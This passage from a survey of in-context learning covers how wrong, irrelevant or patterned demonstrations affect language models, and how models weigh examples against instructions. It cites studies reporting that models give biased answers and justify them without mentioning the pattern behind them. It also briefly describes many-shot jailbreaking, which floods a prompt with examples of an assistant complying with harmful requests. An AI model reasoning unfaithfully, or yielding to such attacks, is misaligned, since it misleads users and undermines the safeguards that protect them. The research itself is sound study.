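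$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

The slope $\beta_1$ measures how much the labels matter. It averaged about 0.31 in the main setup, so each percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points, and making half the labels wrong would lower it by about 15. The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, with the highest value on a collection of hate speech. On that collection, the gap between all-correct and all-wrong labels was as large as 80 points for GPT-J.

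That extreme case is hard to interpret because the dataset is unbalanced. Suppose 90% of the posts in a prompt are harmless. Reversing every label turns a prompt with mostly "harmless" labels into one with mostly "hateful" labels. A model that repeats the most common label would go from about 90% correct to about 10%, even if it ignored which label went with which post. Yoo and colleagues checked for this by balancing the labels in the demonstrations for the unbalanced datasets. Sensitivity fell, but the slope was still 0.31 for GPT-J and 0.19 for the larger GPT-NeoX. Correct labels do matter, though less than the extreme case suggests.

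### Robustness or failure to read

A model that gives the same answers despite wrong labels may have discounted the errors, or it may never have used the labels. Yoo and colleagues found that the tasks with slopes below 0.1 were ones where the model struggled to beat guessing even with correct labels. The low slopes on those tasks don't show robustness, because the model was learning little or nothing from the demonstrations.

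In a study by Min and colleagues, random labels hurt MetaICL the least, lowering its score by between 0.1 and 0.9 points. MetaICL is a small model with extra training in how to learn from demonstrations. Min and colleagues suspect that this training taught it to use the simplest features of a prompt, such as its format, and to ignore how inputs and labels are paired. A test with random labels alone would rank MetaICL as the most robust model in the study, though it might also be one of the worst at picking up a user's unusual rule.

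Some ways of reducing sensitivity to wrong labels look better than others. In experiments by Yoo and colleagues, describing the task in more detail in the prompt reduced sensitivity without lowering accuracy. This is sensible, because a reader who already knows the task has less reason to trust an odd label.

A test needs both prompts with a few wrong labels and prompts with consistently swapped labels to distinguish a model that is robust to errors from one that ignores the labels. A model that uses the labels well should keep the ordinary answer when one label in eight is wrong and switch when all eight follow a swapped rule. In the worked example, its accuracy by the ordinary labels would stay high up to six contradictions and then drop sharply. Accuracy would not drop at all for a model that ignores the labels, and it would decline steadily from the first error for one that copies them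 without weighing them. The straight lines in the 2022 study fit a steady decline better than a sharp drop, but they can't prove it, since averaging many sharp drops at different points also produces a gradual slope.

### Where models copy false labels

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked for the point inside a model where wrong labels take effect. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last one produces the answer. The researchers used a method called the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show what the model would answer if it stopped there.

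Halawi and colleagues tested 11 models on 14 classification datasets, with up to 40 demonstrations. In the main experiment, they made every label wrong by a fixed rule that gave each class the name of another. Accuracy was about the same for correct and incorrect demonstrations in the early layers, then diverged sharply. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on almost every dataset. With incorrect demonstrations, the later layers made the answers worse, which the researchers call "overthinking".

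The table shows average accuracy for three of the models, with and without the later layers.

| Model | Wrong labels, full model | Wrong labels, late layers off | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, late layers off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Only the improvement in GPT-J is much larger than the statistical error of about 1.5 points.

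The researchers then searched GPT-J for the attention heads responsible, looking for those that attend to the labels of earlier inputs from the same class as the query and make those labels more likely. If the earlier vegetables all have the label "sport", such a head makes the model more likely to answer "sport" for "beet". Switching off five of these heads, about 1% of the total, reduced the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect demonstrations by 38.9% on average and barely affected accuracy with correct labels. Switching off five random heads had little effect.

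This shows convincingly how GPT-J copies labels, but not that copying them is a fault. The wrong labels followed a fixed rule, and a user whose own rule swaps the labels would want the model to copy them. By the earlier calculation, copying is also the right response to 40 consistent demonstrations. Halawi and colleagues reply that people often make consistent errors, and give the example of an inexperienced programmer who always uses the wrong name for a command. Their point is fair for code, where the error can be checked against facts, but weaker for labels.

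Prompts in which half the labels were correct are closer to real noise. With 40 demonstrations, they lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 12 points, compared with 28 points for the fixed rule. The model should have kept the ordinary answer on these prompts, so the loss is a defect. But switching off the five heads closed this gap by only 15%. Switching them off works best when the labels follow a consistent rule, which is when the user is most likely to have meant them.

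### Wrong labels in newer systems

Wrong labels can also reach a model through a search program that picks stored examples similar to the query. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) studied this with decision models, which choose among listed answers and give each one a probability. For every query, the program found the 20 most similar stored examples and showed the model at most three per label (ten on yes-or-no tasks). Bodner then replaced 30% of the stored labels with plausible wrong ones.

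The model Jev lost 7.0 percentage points of accuracy, and six other models lost 12.6 on average. Four of those six did worse than they did with no examples. With 10% of the labels wrong, examples still raised Jev's accuracy by 8.1 points. Checking a tenth of the stored labels recovered only about one point.

A wrong label removes a piece of good evidence and adds a piece of bad evidence. Bodner separated these effects by comparing deleted examples with mislabeled ones. Deleting the affected examples lowered Jev's score by 13.1 points less than giving them wrong labels, so the bad evidence caused much of the damage. Errors also did more harm when they all used the same wrong label than when they were spread over several. The difference was 13.8 points for Jev and between 2.8 and 10.1 for the other six models.

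Some of this reaction is reasonable. Errors look like a rule only when they all point in one direction. The wrong labels were also plausible and were attached to texts much like the query. If a bank had filed three nearly identical complaints under "card not working", a new employee would probably file the next one there too, even if "card declined" seemed more natural. That makes these labels harder to dismiss than the random ones of 2022, and it may explain why they did more harm.

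### When every label is the same

Liu reported a more extreme failure in May 2026. The main task was to decide whether a short description, such as "barks, fetches sticks", fits a dog or a cat. Each prompt had eight demonstrations, all labeled "cat", and the queries described dogs. Six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters preferred "dog" at most 12% of the time, and four never did. When the demonstrations had equal numbers of "dog" and "cat" labels, the models scored between 51% and 86%. Three of the models showed the same pattern for positive and negative reviews, hot and cold, and big and small.

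Whether this is a failure depends on which animals the eight demonstrations described. Liu reports the labels but doesn't say clearly what the animals were. If all eight were cats, every label was correct, and the prompt contained a one-sided selection but no noise. If some were dogs, those labels were wrong.

Suppose a reader gives a 99% probability to the ordinary rule, with 5% slips as before, and 1% to a rule that every answer is "cat".

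| The eight descriptions, all labeled "cat" | Chance that the answer is always "cat" | Best guess for a dog's label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight cats | 1.5% | "dog" |
| Four cats and four dogs | over 99.9% | "cat" |
| Eight dogs | over 99.9% | "cat" |

Eight correctly labeled cats reveal almost nothing about how the user labels dogs, so a model that then calls a barking animal a cat has made a serious mistake. After four mislabeled dogs, "cat" is the reasonable prediction, and 0% accuracy is what an ideal predictor would score. (An assistant should still point out that a task with only one answer is an odd thing to want.)

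Other results from the same experiments are easier to interpret. One correct "dog" example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last of the eight, but had no effect when it came first. The example provides the same evidence in either position, so the evidence can't explain the difference. The low scores with balanced labels are also striking, because several of the models got 90% to 100% right with no demonstrations. For the smallest models, eight demonstrations seem to have lowered accuracy even when the labels were balanced.

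All six were base models. Liu also tried two instruction-tuned models and found drops of 52 to 87 points when the prompt was plain text. When Llama 3.2 3B Instruct received the prompt in its normal chat format, the gap between one-label and balanced prompts shrank to 18 points. With Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the chat format reversed the effect, and the one-label prompts did better than the balanced ones. Two small models are too few to predict what a current assistant would do, but the Llama result suggests that the collapse is partly a side effect of treating the prompt as text to continue.

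### Does the collapse refute the Bayesian account?

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a model uses demonstrations to infer a hidden concept that they share. Liu argues that the new results are inconsistent with this, partly because random nonsense labels fit no concept, so a model doing Bayesian inference should learn nothing from them and go back to sensible answers. The nonsense labels in the previous section instead received 42% to 67% of the models' probability and left almost none for "dog".

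But a Bayesian reader would learn which words can appear as labels. If the reader starts with no opinion about how common nonsense labels are and sees eight in eight examples, the standard estimate of the probability that the ninth will also be nonsense is (8 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 90%. By this standard, the models were too slow to accept the new labels. The post from the Stanford AI Lab lists the set of outputs among the things a prompt gives evidence about, so this inference fits the account.

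Liu describes the demonstrated labels as a closed list from which the model must choose. The results with ordinary words don't quite fit that description, because two of three models gave a good deal of probability to a label that wasn't in the prompt. In a version with four animals, the demonstrations left out "dog" and the queries described dogs. Llama 3.2 1B gave "dog" a probability of 0.345 and Qwen3 8B gave it 0.409, while Pythia-1B gave it only 0.035.

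The other argument concerns the models' internal states. When all labels were "cat", the logit lens showed the right answer almost 100% of the time in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B, but 0% by layer 14. Liu argues that no Bayesian calculation would find the correct answer and then discard it. This doesn't follow, because a program could work out the ordinary answer first and then adjust it for the demonstrations, and its final output could still be exactly Bayesian. Accuracy also fell from nearly 100% to 49% with balanced labels, so the late layers lowered accuracy even when the demonstrations weren't misleading.

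The effect of position is a better objection than the nonsense labels, at least to the idea that models weigh demonstrations as an ideal reader would. It's less clearly an objection to Xie and colleagues, whose own small models, trained on synthetic text, were also sensitive to the order of examples. Their mathematical result is also narrower than the debate suggests. As *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, it holds under specific assumptions about the training data and doesn't prove that models do Bayesian inference on arbitrary prompts. The nonsense labels do little to change the Bayesian account, which remains a useful approximation that fails in some known ways.

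### Limiting the damage

As an easy defense, Liu suggests ending every prompt with a correctly labeled example of a different class. This relies on the models giving the last example far too much weight, so it would stop working if developers fixed that.

Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, adjust the attention temperature, the number by which a model divides its attention scores before turning them into shares of attention. (This is separate from the temperature that controls random sampling.) If two demonstrations score 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them 88% and 12% of the attention, and a temperature of 2 gives them 73% and 27%. A higher temperature therefore makes it harder for a single wrong demonstration to dominate.

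A derivation for a simplified model that predicts numbers shows that the temperature with the smallest error rises with the noise in the demonstrations, and that the noise matters less as the number of demonstrations grows. Adjusting the temperature also improved GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on question answering with noisy demonstrations. The method can reduce the influence of errors, but it cannot distinguish them from deliberate exceptions.

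A more ambitious safeguard, first released in October 2025, limits how much worse demonstrations can make a model than its own zero-shot answer. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, give the example of a busy nurse who accidentally marks a non-urgent case as urgent in a demonstration. Their method builds on the finding that wrong labels take effect in the later layers:

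1. After each layer in the second half of the model, compute the probability of each allowed label.
2. If the highest probability reaches a threshold $\lambda$, stop and give that answer.
3. If no layer reaches the threshold, discard the demonstrations and give the zero-shot answer.

The threshold comes from a set of test cases with known answers. For each case, the method computes

$$\ell_c = \text{error with demonstrations} - \text{error without them}$$

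which is 1 if the demonstrations spoiled a right answer, −1 if they corrected a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. The developer chooses a tolerance, such as 0.05, and a statistical test finds a threshold that should keep the average of $\ell_c$ below it. With that tolerance, the demonstrations may cause at most five more errors per 100 queries than the model would make without them.

The average stayed within the tolerance every time on eight classification tasks and four versions of Llama, with a mixture of correct and incorrect demonstrations. Wynn and colleagues also tried the method on open questions with a supporting passage. The method fell back on the zero-shot answer for 3.0% of misleading passages and 0.9% of helpful ones. When it did so for a misleading passage, the zero-shot answer was better 71% of the time.

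The guarantee covers only the average, so gains on some prompts can offset losses on others. Suppose demonstrations raise accuracy by 20 points for half of the users and lower it by 30 points for the other half. The average loss is 5 points, which is within the tolerance even though half the users are much worse off. An older version of the test would rule this out because it counts every improvement as zero. Wynn and colleagues dropped that rule because it made the method slower and too cautious, and they acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't protect against particular bad prompts. The guarantee also assumes that future prompts resemble the test cases.

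The safeguard also depends on who decides what counts as an error. If the test cases use ordinary labels, the method will treat a deliberate swap as corrupted data and choose a threshold that resists it. A developer who wants to respect unusual rules would have to include test cases from users who have such rules, and score the answers by what those users wanted.

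## Irrelevant and unrepresentative examples

A demonstration can mislead a model even when its label is correct. The demonstration may have nothing to do with the task, belong to a task the user has already finished, or show an input very unlike the query. Correct demonstrations can also form a pattern by accident, as when the right answer to every quiz question is "A".

| Case | Example | What the assistant should do |
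| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated to the task | A fact about boiling water among the film reviews | Ignore it |
| Left over from an earlier task | Reviews sorted by language, before the user asks about sentiment | Drop the old rule, but keep preferences that still apply, such as one-word answers |
| Correct but unlike the query | A sarcastic review labeled "negative", before a plainly worded query | Keep the answer to a clear query, but use the example on unclear ones |
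| Accidental pattern | Five quiz questions whose right answer is always "A" | Ignore the pattern and answer the question |

The letters in a quiz are arbitrary, so a run of "A" answers is no evidence about the next question's subject. When labels do have a meaning, an uneven mix of them can be informative. For example, if 19 of 20 messages to a company are harmless, a reader can reasonably lean towards "harmless" in a doubtful case.

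### Correct examples that lower accuracy

In the film-review experiment from the first section, Qiu and colleagues gave fifteen models 32 demonstrations, reversing the sentiment of some and changing their labels to match. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" (positive) became "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" (negative). The queries stayed ordinary. Every demonstration repeated the instruction to do sentiment analysis, so the models had little reason to mistake the task. The control used neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east".

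The table shows average accuracy over 100 random runs, in percent, for seven of the models.

| Model | No demonstrations | 32 ordinary | Half edited | 75% edited | All edited | All neutral facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 80.3 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 90.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 95.9 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
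| Llama 2 70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.0 | 96.8 | 96.9 | 95.7 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

No model lost more than 1.5 points when a quarter of the demonstrations were edited, but when all of them were edited, seven of the fifteen models scored more than a point below their zero-shot accuracy. Neutral facts did much less harm. Only three models scored below their zero-shot accuracy when every demonstration was a neutral fact. This is surprising because the edited reviews were all labeled correctly, while a fact about the sun has no correct sentiment label.

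Qiu and colleagues suggest that the drop occurs because a model shown many reviews in which a small change reverses the sentiment may come to expect reversals and apply them to ordinary queries. Copying could also explain much of the drop. An edited review looks almost the same as an ordinary one but has the opposite label, so a model that copies the label of the most similar demonstration would often be wrong. A further test fits this explanation, since small numbers of edited reviews did less harm when they looked less like the originals.

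The position of the edited reviews also mattered, but its effect varied by model. With 24 of 32 edited, Llama 2 7B scored 77.5% when the edited ones came last and 81.1% when they came first. Llama 3.1 8B scored 97.1% and 83.4%, so a bias towards recent examples can't fully explain these differences.

### Logic and mathematics problems

Qiu and colleagues altered logic puzzle demonstrations by adding distracting facts and shuffling the premises, but kept the worked reasoning and the answer in each. With all eight demonstrations altered, no model lost more than 0.8 points on easy puzzles. On hard ones, Qwen2.5 14B fell from 74.5% to 67.6% and Llama 3.1 70B from 75.0% to 69.7%, though both still scored about 11 points higher than without demonstrations. Nine of the twelve models did better on hard puzzles with altered demonstrations than with none, so the alterations mostly made the demonstrations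 less helpful rather than harmful.

In the mathematics test, the researchers added irrelevant numbers to the demonstrations, such as the weight of some marbles in a problem about counting them. They tested only Llama 2, with 16 demonstrations. On complex problems, the 7-billion-parameter version fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the two larger versions did not decline. On simple problems, the 70-billion version fell from 73.5% to 67.1% and the 13-billion version improved slightly, so larger versions weren't always more robust.

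### Correctness and usefulness

Qiu and colleagues separate two properties of a demonstration. Let $g$ be the rule that gives the right output for any input. Demonstration $i$ is correct if

$$y_i = g(x_i)$$

Its usefulness also depends on the other demonstrations and on the queries. Let $R_Q(D)$ be the model's error rate on queries of type $Q$ after it sees the set $D$, and let $D \setminus i$ be that set without demonstration $i$. The usefulness of $i$ is

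$$\Delta R_Q(D, i) = R_Q(D \setminus i) - R_Q(D)$$

The value is positive if the demonstration lowers the error rate and negative if it raises it. The same subtraction gives the usefulness of a whole set. Llama 2 7B had an error rate of 3.6% without demonstrations and 43.1% with 32 edited ones, so the set had a usefulness of −39.5 points, even though every label in it was correct.

To see when a single edited demonstration does harm, let $w$ be its share of the model's attention to the demonstrations, in a loose sense, and $m$ the share that all edited demonstrations have together. Removing it changes $m$ to $(m - w)/(1 - w)$, which gives approximately

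$$\Delta R_Q(D, i) \approx -\frac{w(1-m)}{1-w}\,\frac{\partial R_Q}{\partial m}$$

The fraction is positive, so the sign depends only on whether errors increase or decrease as edited demonstrations gain influence. If half of the 32 demonstrations are edited and all count equally, the fraction is about 0.016. Llama 2 7B's error rate rose by 14.7 points as the edited share went from 50% to 75%, or 58.8 points per unit of $m$. At that rate, each edited demonstration raises the error rate by about 0.9 points.

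Demonstrations that resemble the query aren't always useful. In one experiment in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random demonstrations with retrieved ones cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. The retrieved demonstrations were much longer. Using fewer of them, to match the original total length, brought accuracy back to about 68%, so length was probably the main problem.

### What an unusual example can tell the model

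Full invariance would require every answer to stay the same when an unusual but correct demonstration replaces an ordinary one. That would discard information, because an unusual demonstration may show what kind of inputs the user expects. Qiu and colleagues tested this by editing the queries too. These are the accuracies on edited queries, in percent:

| Model | No demonstrations | 32 ordinary | A quarter edited | All edited |
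| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.1 | 37.3 | 85.2 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 84.5 | 46.1 | 66.2 | 93.9 |
| Gemma 4 4B | 72.7 | 41.4 | 75.9 | 84.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 93.6 | 48.0 | 51.9 | 88.7 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 52.7 | 46.1 | 42.5 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 58.2 | 39.2 | 24.6 | 15.8 |

Editing a quarter of the demonstrations raised accuracy on edited queries in 13 of the 15 models, usually with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary queries. This is a good reason for developers to include some unusual cases. The two smallest recent models got worse, which neither copying nor a shift in evidence explains.

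However, part of the gain only reverses a loss caused by ordinary demonstrations, which had lowered Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy on edited queries by 42 points. Most people need no example to see that "I can't say this film is wonderful" is unfavorable, and a model that understood the sentence would do well with either set of demonstrations.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) found similar evidence in arithmetic. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, they added one irrelevant sentence to school problems, such as a remark about the age of someone's father. For at most 18% of the problems they could originally solve, OpenAI's models of the time were still right no matter which irrelevant sentence was added. But accuracy improved when the demonstration included an irrelevant fact (Liz's four peaches, in a problem about apples) and a solution that ignored it, so an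 irrelevant detail in a demonstration can teach a model to ignore such details.

Newer models still have trouble with irrelevant facts in the problem itself. *DAGGER* (2026) tested models on mathematics problems in Bengali. Reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points and wrote about five times as much text as standard models. Yang, Huang and colleagues found in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) that training on strong distractions helped.

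An example can also clarify an ambiguous query. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russia and the Russian language came first, the model's top answers shifted to "Spanish" and similar words. The added sentence showed what kind of answer to give, even though it didn't contain the answer.

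A calculation with invented numbers shows how much such evidence should matter. Suppose the query is "Another masterpiece from this director", which is sincere 90% of the time in an ordinary collection of reviews but 20% of the time in a sarcastic one. A reader who is 90% sure that the collection is ordinary gives "positive" a probability of 0.83. If the demonstrations then include a sarcastic review that is 15 times as probable in a sarcastic collection as in an ordinary one, the chance that the collection is sarcastic rises from 10% to 62.5%, and the probability of "positive" falls to 0.46. For a plainer query, which is positive 99% of the time in an ordinary collection and 90% in a sarcastic one, the probability falls only from 0.98 to 0.93.

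A fair test would therefore use both clear and ambiguous queries. Unusual demonstrations shouldn't change the answers to clear queries, but they may reasonably change the answers to ambiguous ones.

### Examples left over from another task

Rød and colleagues studied prompts in which the task changes partway through. They trained small models from scratch to predict numbers. One task was linear (the output was a weighted sum of two inputs), and the other was quadratic (the output was a weighted sum of their squares). The test prompts contained up to 20 linear examples, then up to 20 quadratic ones, then a quadratic query.

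More linear examples generally increased the error. More quadratic examples reduced it, but each additional one helped less, especially after a long run of linear examples. Models trained on linear functions first and quadratic ones second recovered fastest, while models trained on a random mixture from the start recovered least. But the models that recovered fastest did much worse when the examples switched from quadratic to linear, so they had probably lost some of their ability to predict linear functions.

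Rød and colleagues deliberately kept task switches out of the training prompts, and the test prompts didn't announce them. A human reader who had only seen one rule per prompt would also be slow to suspect a second. An assistant's failure to switch tasks is harder to excuse when a user writes "now sort these by sentiment instead". The researchers caution that their results provide little evidence about the size of the effect in frontier models.

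*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested full-size assistants by putting unrelated material in front of eleven sets of test problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 after an unrelated document and to 62.5 after an unrelated conversation. The unrelated conversation lowered the score only from 87.7 to 83.3 on competition mathematics, but from 74.8 to 40.0 on simulated customer service for a shop. Material written to resemble the question lowered the average most, to 48.0. The test measures distraction more than confusion between tasks, because the conversations didn't demonstrate a competing rule. Current models may do better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which dates from 2025.

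Deleting old material is the simplest remedy. Rød and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Coleman and colleagues with the model Vicuna-13B. The model answered every question correctly when the prompt held one story, but only about 75% when it held eight. Keeping only a fixed number of recent stories stabilized its accuracy, but summarizing the old ones didn't help.

### Accidental patterns in the answers

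In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues rearranged the options in a set of demonstrations so that the right answer was always "A". They reported that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose "A" more often and justified these answers in their written reasoning without mentioning the pattern. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025), Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi repeated the test with newer models and found a moderate effect on accuracy. Models trained to reason were about as susceptible as the others and also rarely mentioned the pattern.

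Stronger assistants seem to resist patterns in example answers, at least short ones. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro three example medical questions whose answer was "B", followed by one of 100 test questions. When "B" was wrong, the models chose it only 1% to 2% of the time. But three answers are a weak pattern, since with four options, three random answers share a letter one time in 16. The same models followed an explicit false hint 74% to 85% of the time.

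Ordinary demonstrations can unintentionally have a similar effect. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the right answer in MMLU questions to each of the four letters in turn. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst letter.

| Model | No demonstrations | Five demonstrations | Five with worked reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
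| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 |

The researchers suspect that the right answers in the five demonstrations were unevenly spread over the answer letters. They didn't test a balanced set, so the cause is uncertain. Worked reasoning nearly removed the gap in most models but widened it in GPT-5.2.

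A regular label order can lower a model's accuracy even when the labels are balanced. Liu gave base models from the Pythia family equal numbers of "cat" and "dog" labels in strict alternation. Models with at least 1 billion parameters scored 72 to 81 points lower in accuracy than they did with the same labels shuffled. The film prompt in the first section has this flaw, since its labels run positive, negative, positive, negative. A model that merely continued the alternation would call the fifth review "positive", which is also the answer most readers would give.

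## When examples and instructions disagree

Many prompts combine demonstrations with an instruction, and the two can contradict each other. For example, a user might write "answer in one sentence" above four demonstrations with three-sentence answers. The assistant cannot follow both, so being responsive means working out which is better evidence of what the user wants.

### Two contradictory prompts

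These four demonstrations show a tone and which facts to include, as well as a length, and the user may have copied them from an older project for the tone and facts. The instruction is only about length. A one-sentence answer is the better default because it follows the instruction and can still match the demonstrations in every other way, whereas an assistant that writes three sentences ignores the instruction completely.

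The demonstrations could still outweigh the instruction if their length looks deliberate. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the instruction is left over from an old template and the user now wants three sentences. If a third of casually written answers have three sentences, four in a row would occur by accident one time in 81, so seeing them raises the chance of a leftover instruction from 2% to 62%. If the user writes three sentences half the time anyway, the chance rises only to 25%.

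In the second prompt, a shop wants to sort its messages:

```
Mark complaints as urgent.

Message: My parcel is two days late.
Priority: routine

Message: The invoice has the wrong address on it.
Priority: routine

Message: The heater you sold me smells of burning.
Priority:
```

The label is most of what these demonstrations convey, so following the instruction means discarding most of their content. But the contradiction has several possible explanations, which don't always lead to different answers:

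| Explanation | Burning heater | A lamp in the wrong color |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The shop has a new policy and pasted in old examples | Urgent | Urgent |
| The instruction is loosely worded and means serious complaints | Urgent | Routine |
| The instruction is out of date | Routine | Routine |

If these explanations have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, "urgent" has a 90% chance of being right for the heater, and the assistant can use it without deciding why the prompt contradicts itself. For the lamp, the chance is only 50%, so it is worth interrupting the user to ask, "Should minor complaints be urgent too?" The answer would also settle every similar message.

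### The case for each policy

An assistant could always follow the instruction. Users could then correct the model by writing one more sentence, and they would have some protection against manipulation. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) describes earlier work on many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a prompt with hundreds of examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. A model that ranked examples above instructions would be easy to attack this way. But people write instructions quickly and leave things out. "Mark complaints as urgent" doesn't say what counts as a complaint, and the examples may be the only place where the user explains it.

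Always following the demonstrations would suit people who know what they want but find it hard to describe. The policy makes most sense if people choose demonstrations in order to communicate, and some evidence suggests they do. In an experiment from *Showing versus Doing*, participants moved across colored tiles with different rewards. Those who only had to do the task took efficient routes, while those who had to show someone else which tiles were safe took detours through several safe types and made loops where two safe colors met. When a user has chosen demonstrations that carefully, an unexpected feature is probably deliberate. But a search program may have picked the demonstrations, and even carefully chosen ones have accidental features, like the alternating labels in the film prompt.

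The remaining policy is to infer the likeliest intent and ask when it is unclear. This handles both example prompts better than a fixed rule does, but it makes the assistant harder to predict, and a model can reason its way to ignoring an instruction it should have followed. Models are also poor judges of when to ask. *ConInstruct* (2025) found that they often fail to acknowledge that two instructions conflict. Prompting them to point out conflicts and request clarification worked, but it also made them ask for clarification when there was no conflict.

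When examples and instructions disagree, an assistant should probably infer what the user intends, with a strong presumption in favor of the instruction. It would follow the instruction on the property the instruction names, and use the examples to decide everything else and to interpret vague words. It should depart from an explicit instruction only if it has good evidence that the user intends something different, and it should tell the user when it does.

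### Instructions against a repeated pattern

Current models often follow a pattern that contradicts their instructions, with much less justification than that. Camassa and Shiller began each conversation with an instruction for all the user's questions, such as answering "USA" every time or translating each question into Russian. They then added between 1 and 50 replies that broke the instruction, such as answering "EU" or translating into French, and presented these as the model's own. The model then answered a new question. The researchers tested 13 models with 35 sets of questions at each of 12 conversation lengths.

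The table shows how often six of the models followed the instruction, averaged over all lengths, and how many contrary replies it took to lower the rate to 50% or less.

| Model | Fixed phrases | Replies needed | Full answers | Replies needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | over 50 | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
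| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

Another table in the paper lists GPT-5.2 at 17% on fixed phrases. The 13 models averaged 27% on fixed phrases and 43% on full answers such as translations or code. Scores on general capability tests didn't predict which models would keep to a fixed phrase.

A follow-up with three models suggests why full answers were more resistant. In one version, the models had to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", but every earlier reply said "economics". They followed the instruction 43% of the time on average, little more than the 39% for "USA". In another version, they had to ignore the question and write one to three sentences on a set topic. They did so 57% or 69% of the time, depending on the topic. Varied wording therefore seems to help models follow an instruction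 more than having to read the question does. Llama 3.3 was an exception, with 93% on classification and 51% and 73% on the two topics.

The classification version is the closest to the complaint prompt, and in it GPT-5.2 followed the instruction in only 17% of cases. A pattern may therefore override an instruction most easily when the output is a one-word label. However, each added reply also moves the instruction further from the final question, so the results don't separate the effects of repetition and distance.

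### Inference or copying?

Following the pattern could sometimes be reasonable, because a user who lets ten French translations pass without comment may be happy with French. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the user wrote "Russian" by mistake and wants French, and that a user who wants Russian would let each French reply pass half the time. After ten replies without a complaint, the chance that the user wants French is 91%. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the user wants Russian and nobody is reading the replies, perhaps because a program is sending the questions. Then the chance that the user wants French never rises above about 9%, however many replies pass without a complaint.

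Camassa and Shiller also ran a version that ruled out this inference. They told the models that the researchers had written the earlier replies, that they would stop doing so at some point, and that the model should then follow the instruction. In the "USA" test, this explanation raised the rate of following the instruction from 14% to 54% for Gemma 3 12B and from 8% to 35% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 7% to 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model that still answers "EU" after this explanation can't be doing so because it inferred that the user wants that answer, so much of the failure must be copying. Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%. The researchers attribute the fall to noise from small samples, but chance would almost never produce so large a drop, even in a single set of 15 trials.

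The written reasoning of another model, Hermes 4 70B, contains examples of both inference and copying. After 43 French translations, the model concluded that the user had probably asked for Russian by mistake, and it answered in French. In another conversation, it noticed that the earlier replies were wrong and decided to answer "USA", but answered "EU". Reasoning still helped a lot on average. For full answers, it raised how often Hermes followed instructions from 4% to 60%, and how often GPT-5.2 did from 57% to 92%.

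The content of the instruction also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 kept to fixed phrases such as "The earth is round" and "I love being helpful" 87% of the time, but to their opposites only 6% of the time. This 81-point gap is hard to defend because the user was equally explicit in both cases. A smaller gap might be reasonable for a model that infers intent, since people ask for false statements less often than true ones.

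### A definition against one sentence of usage

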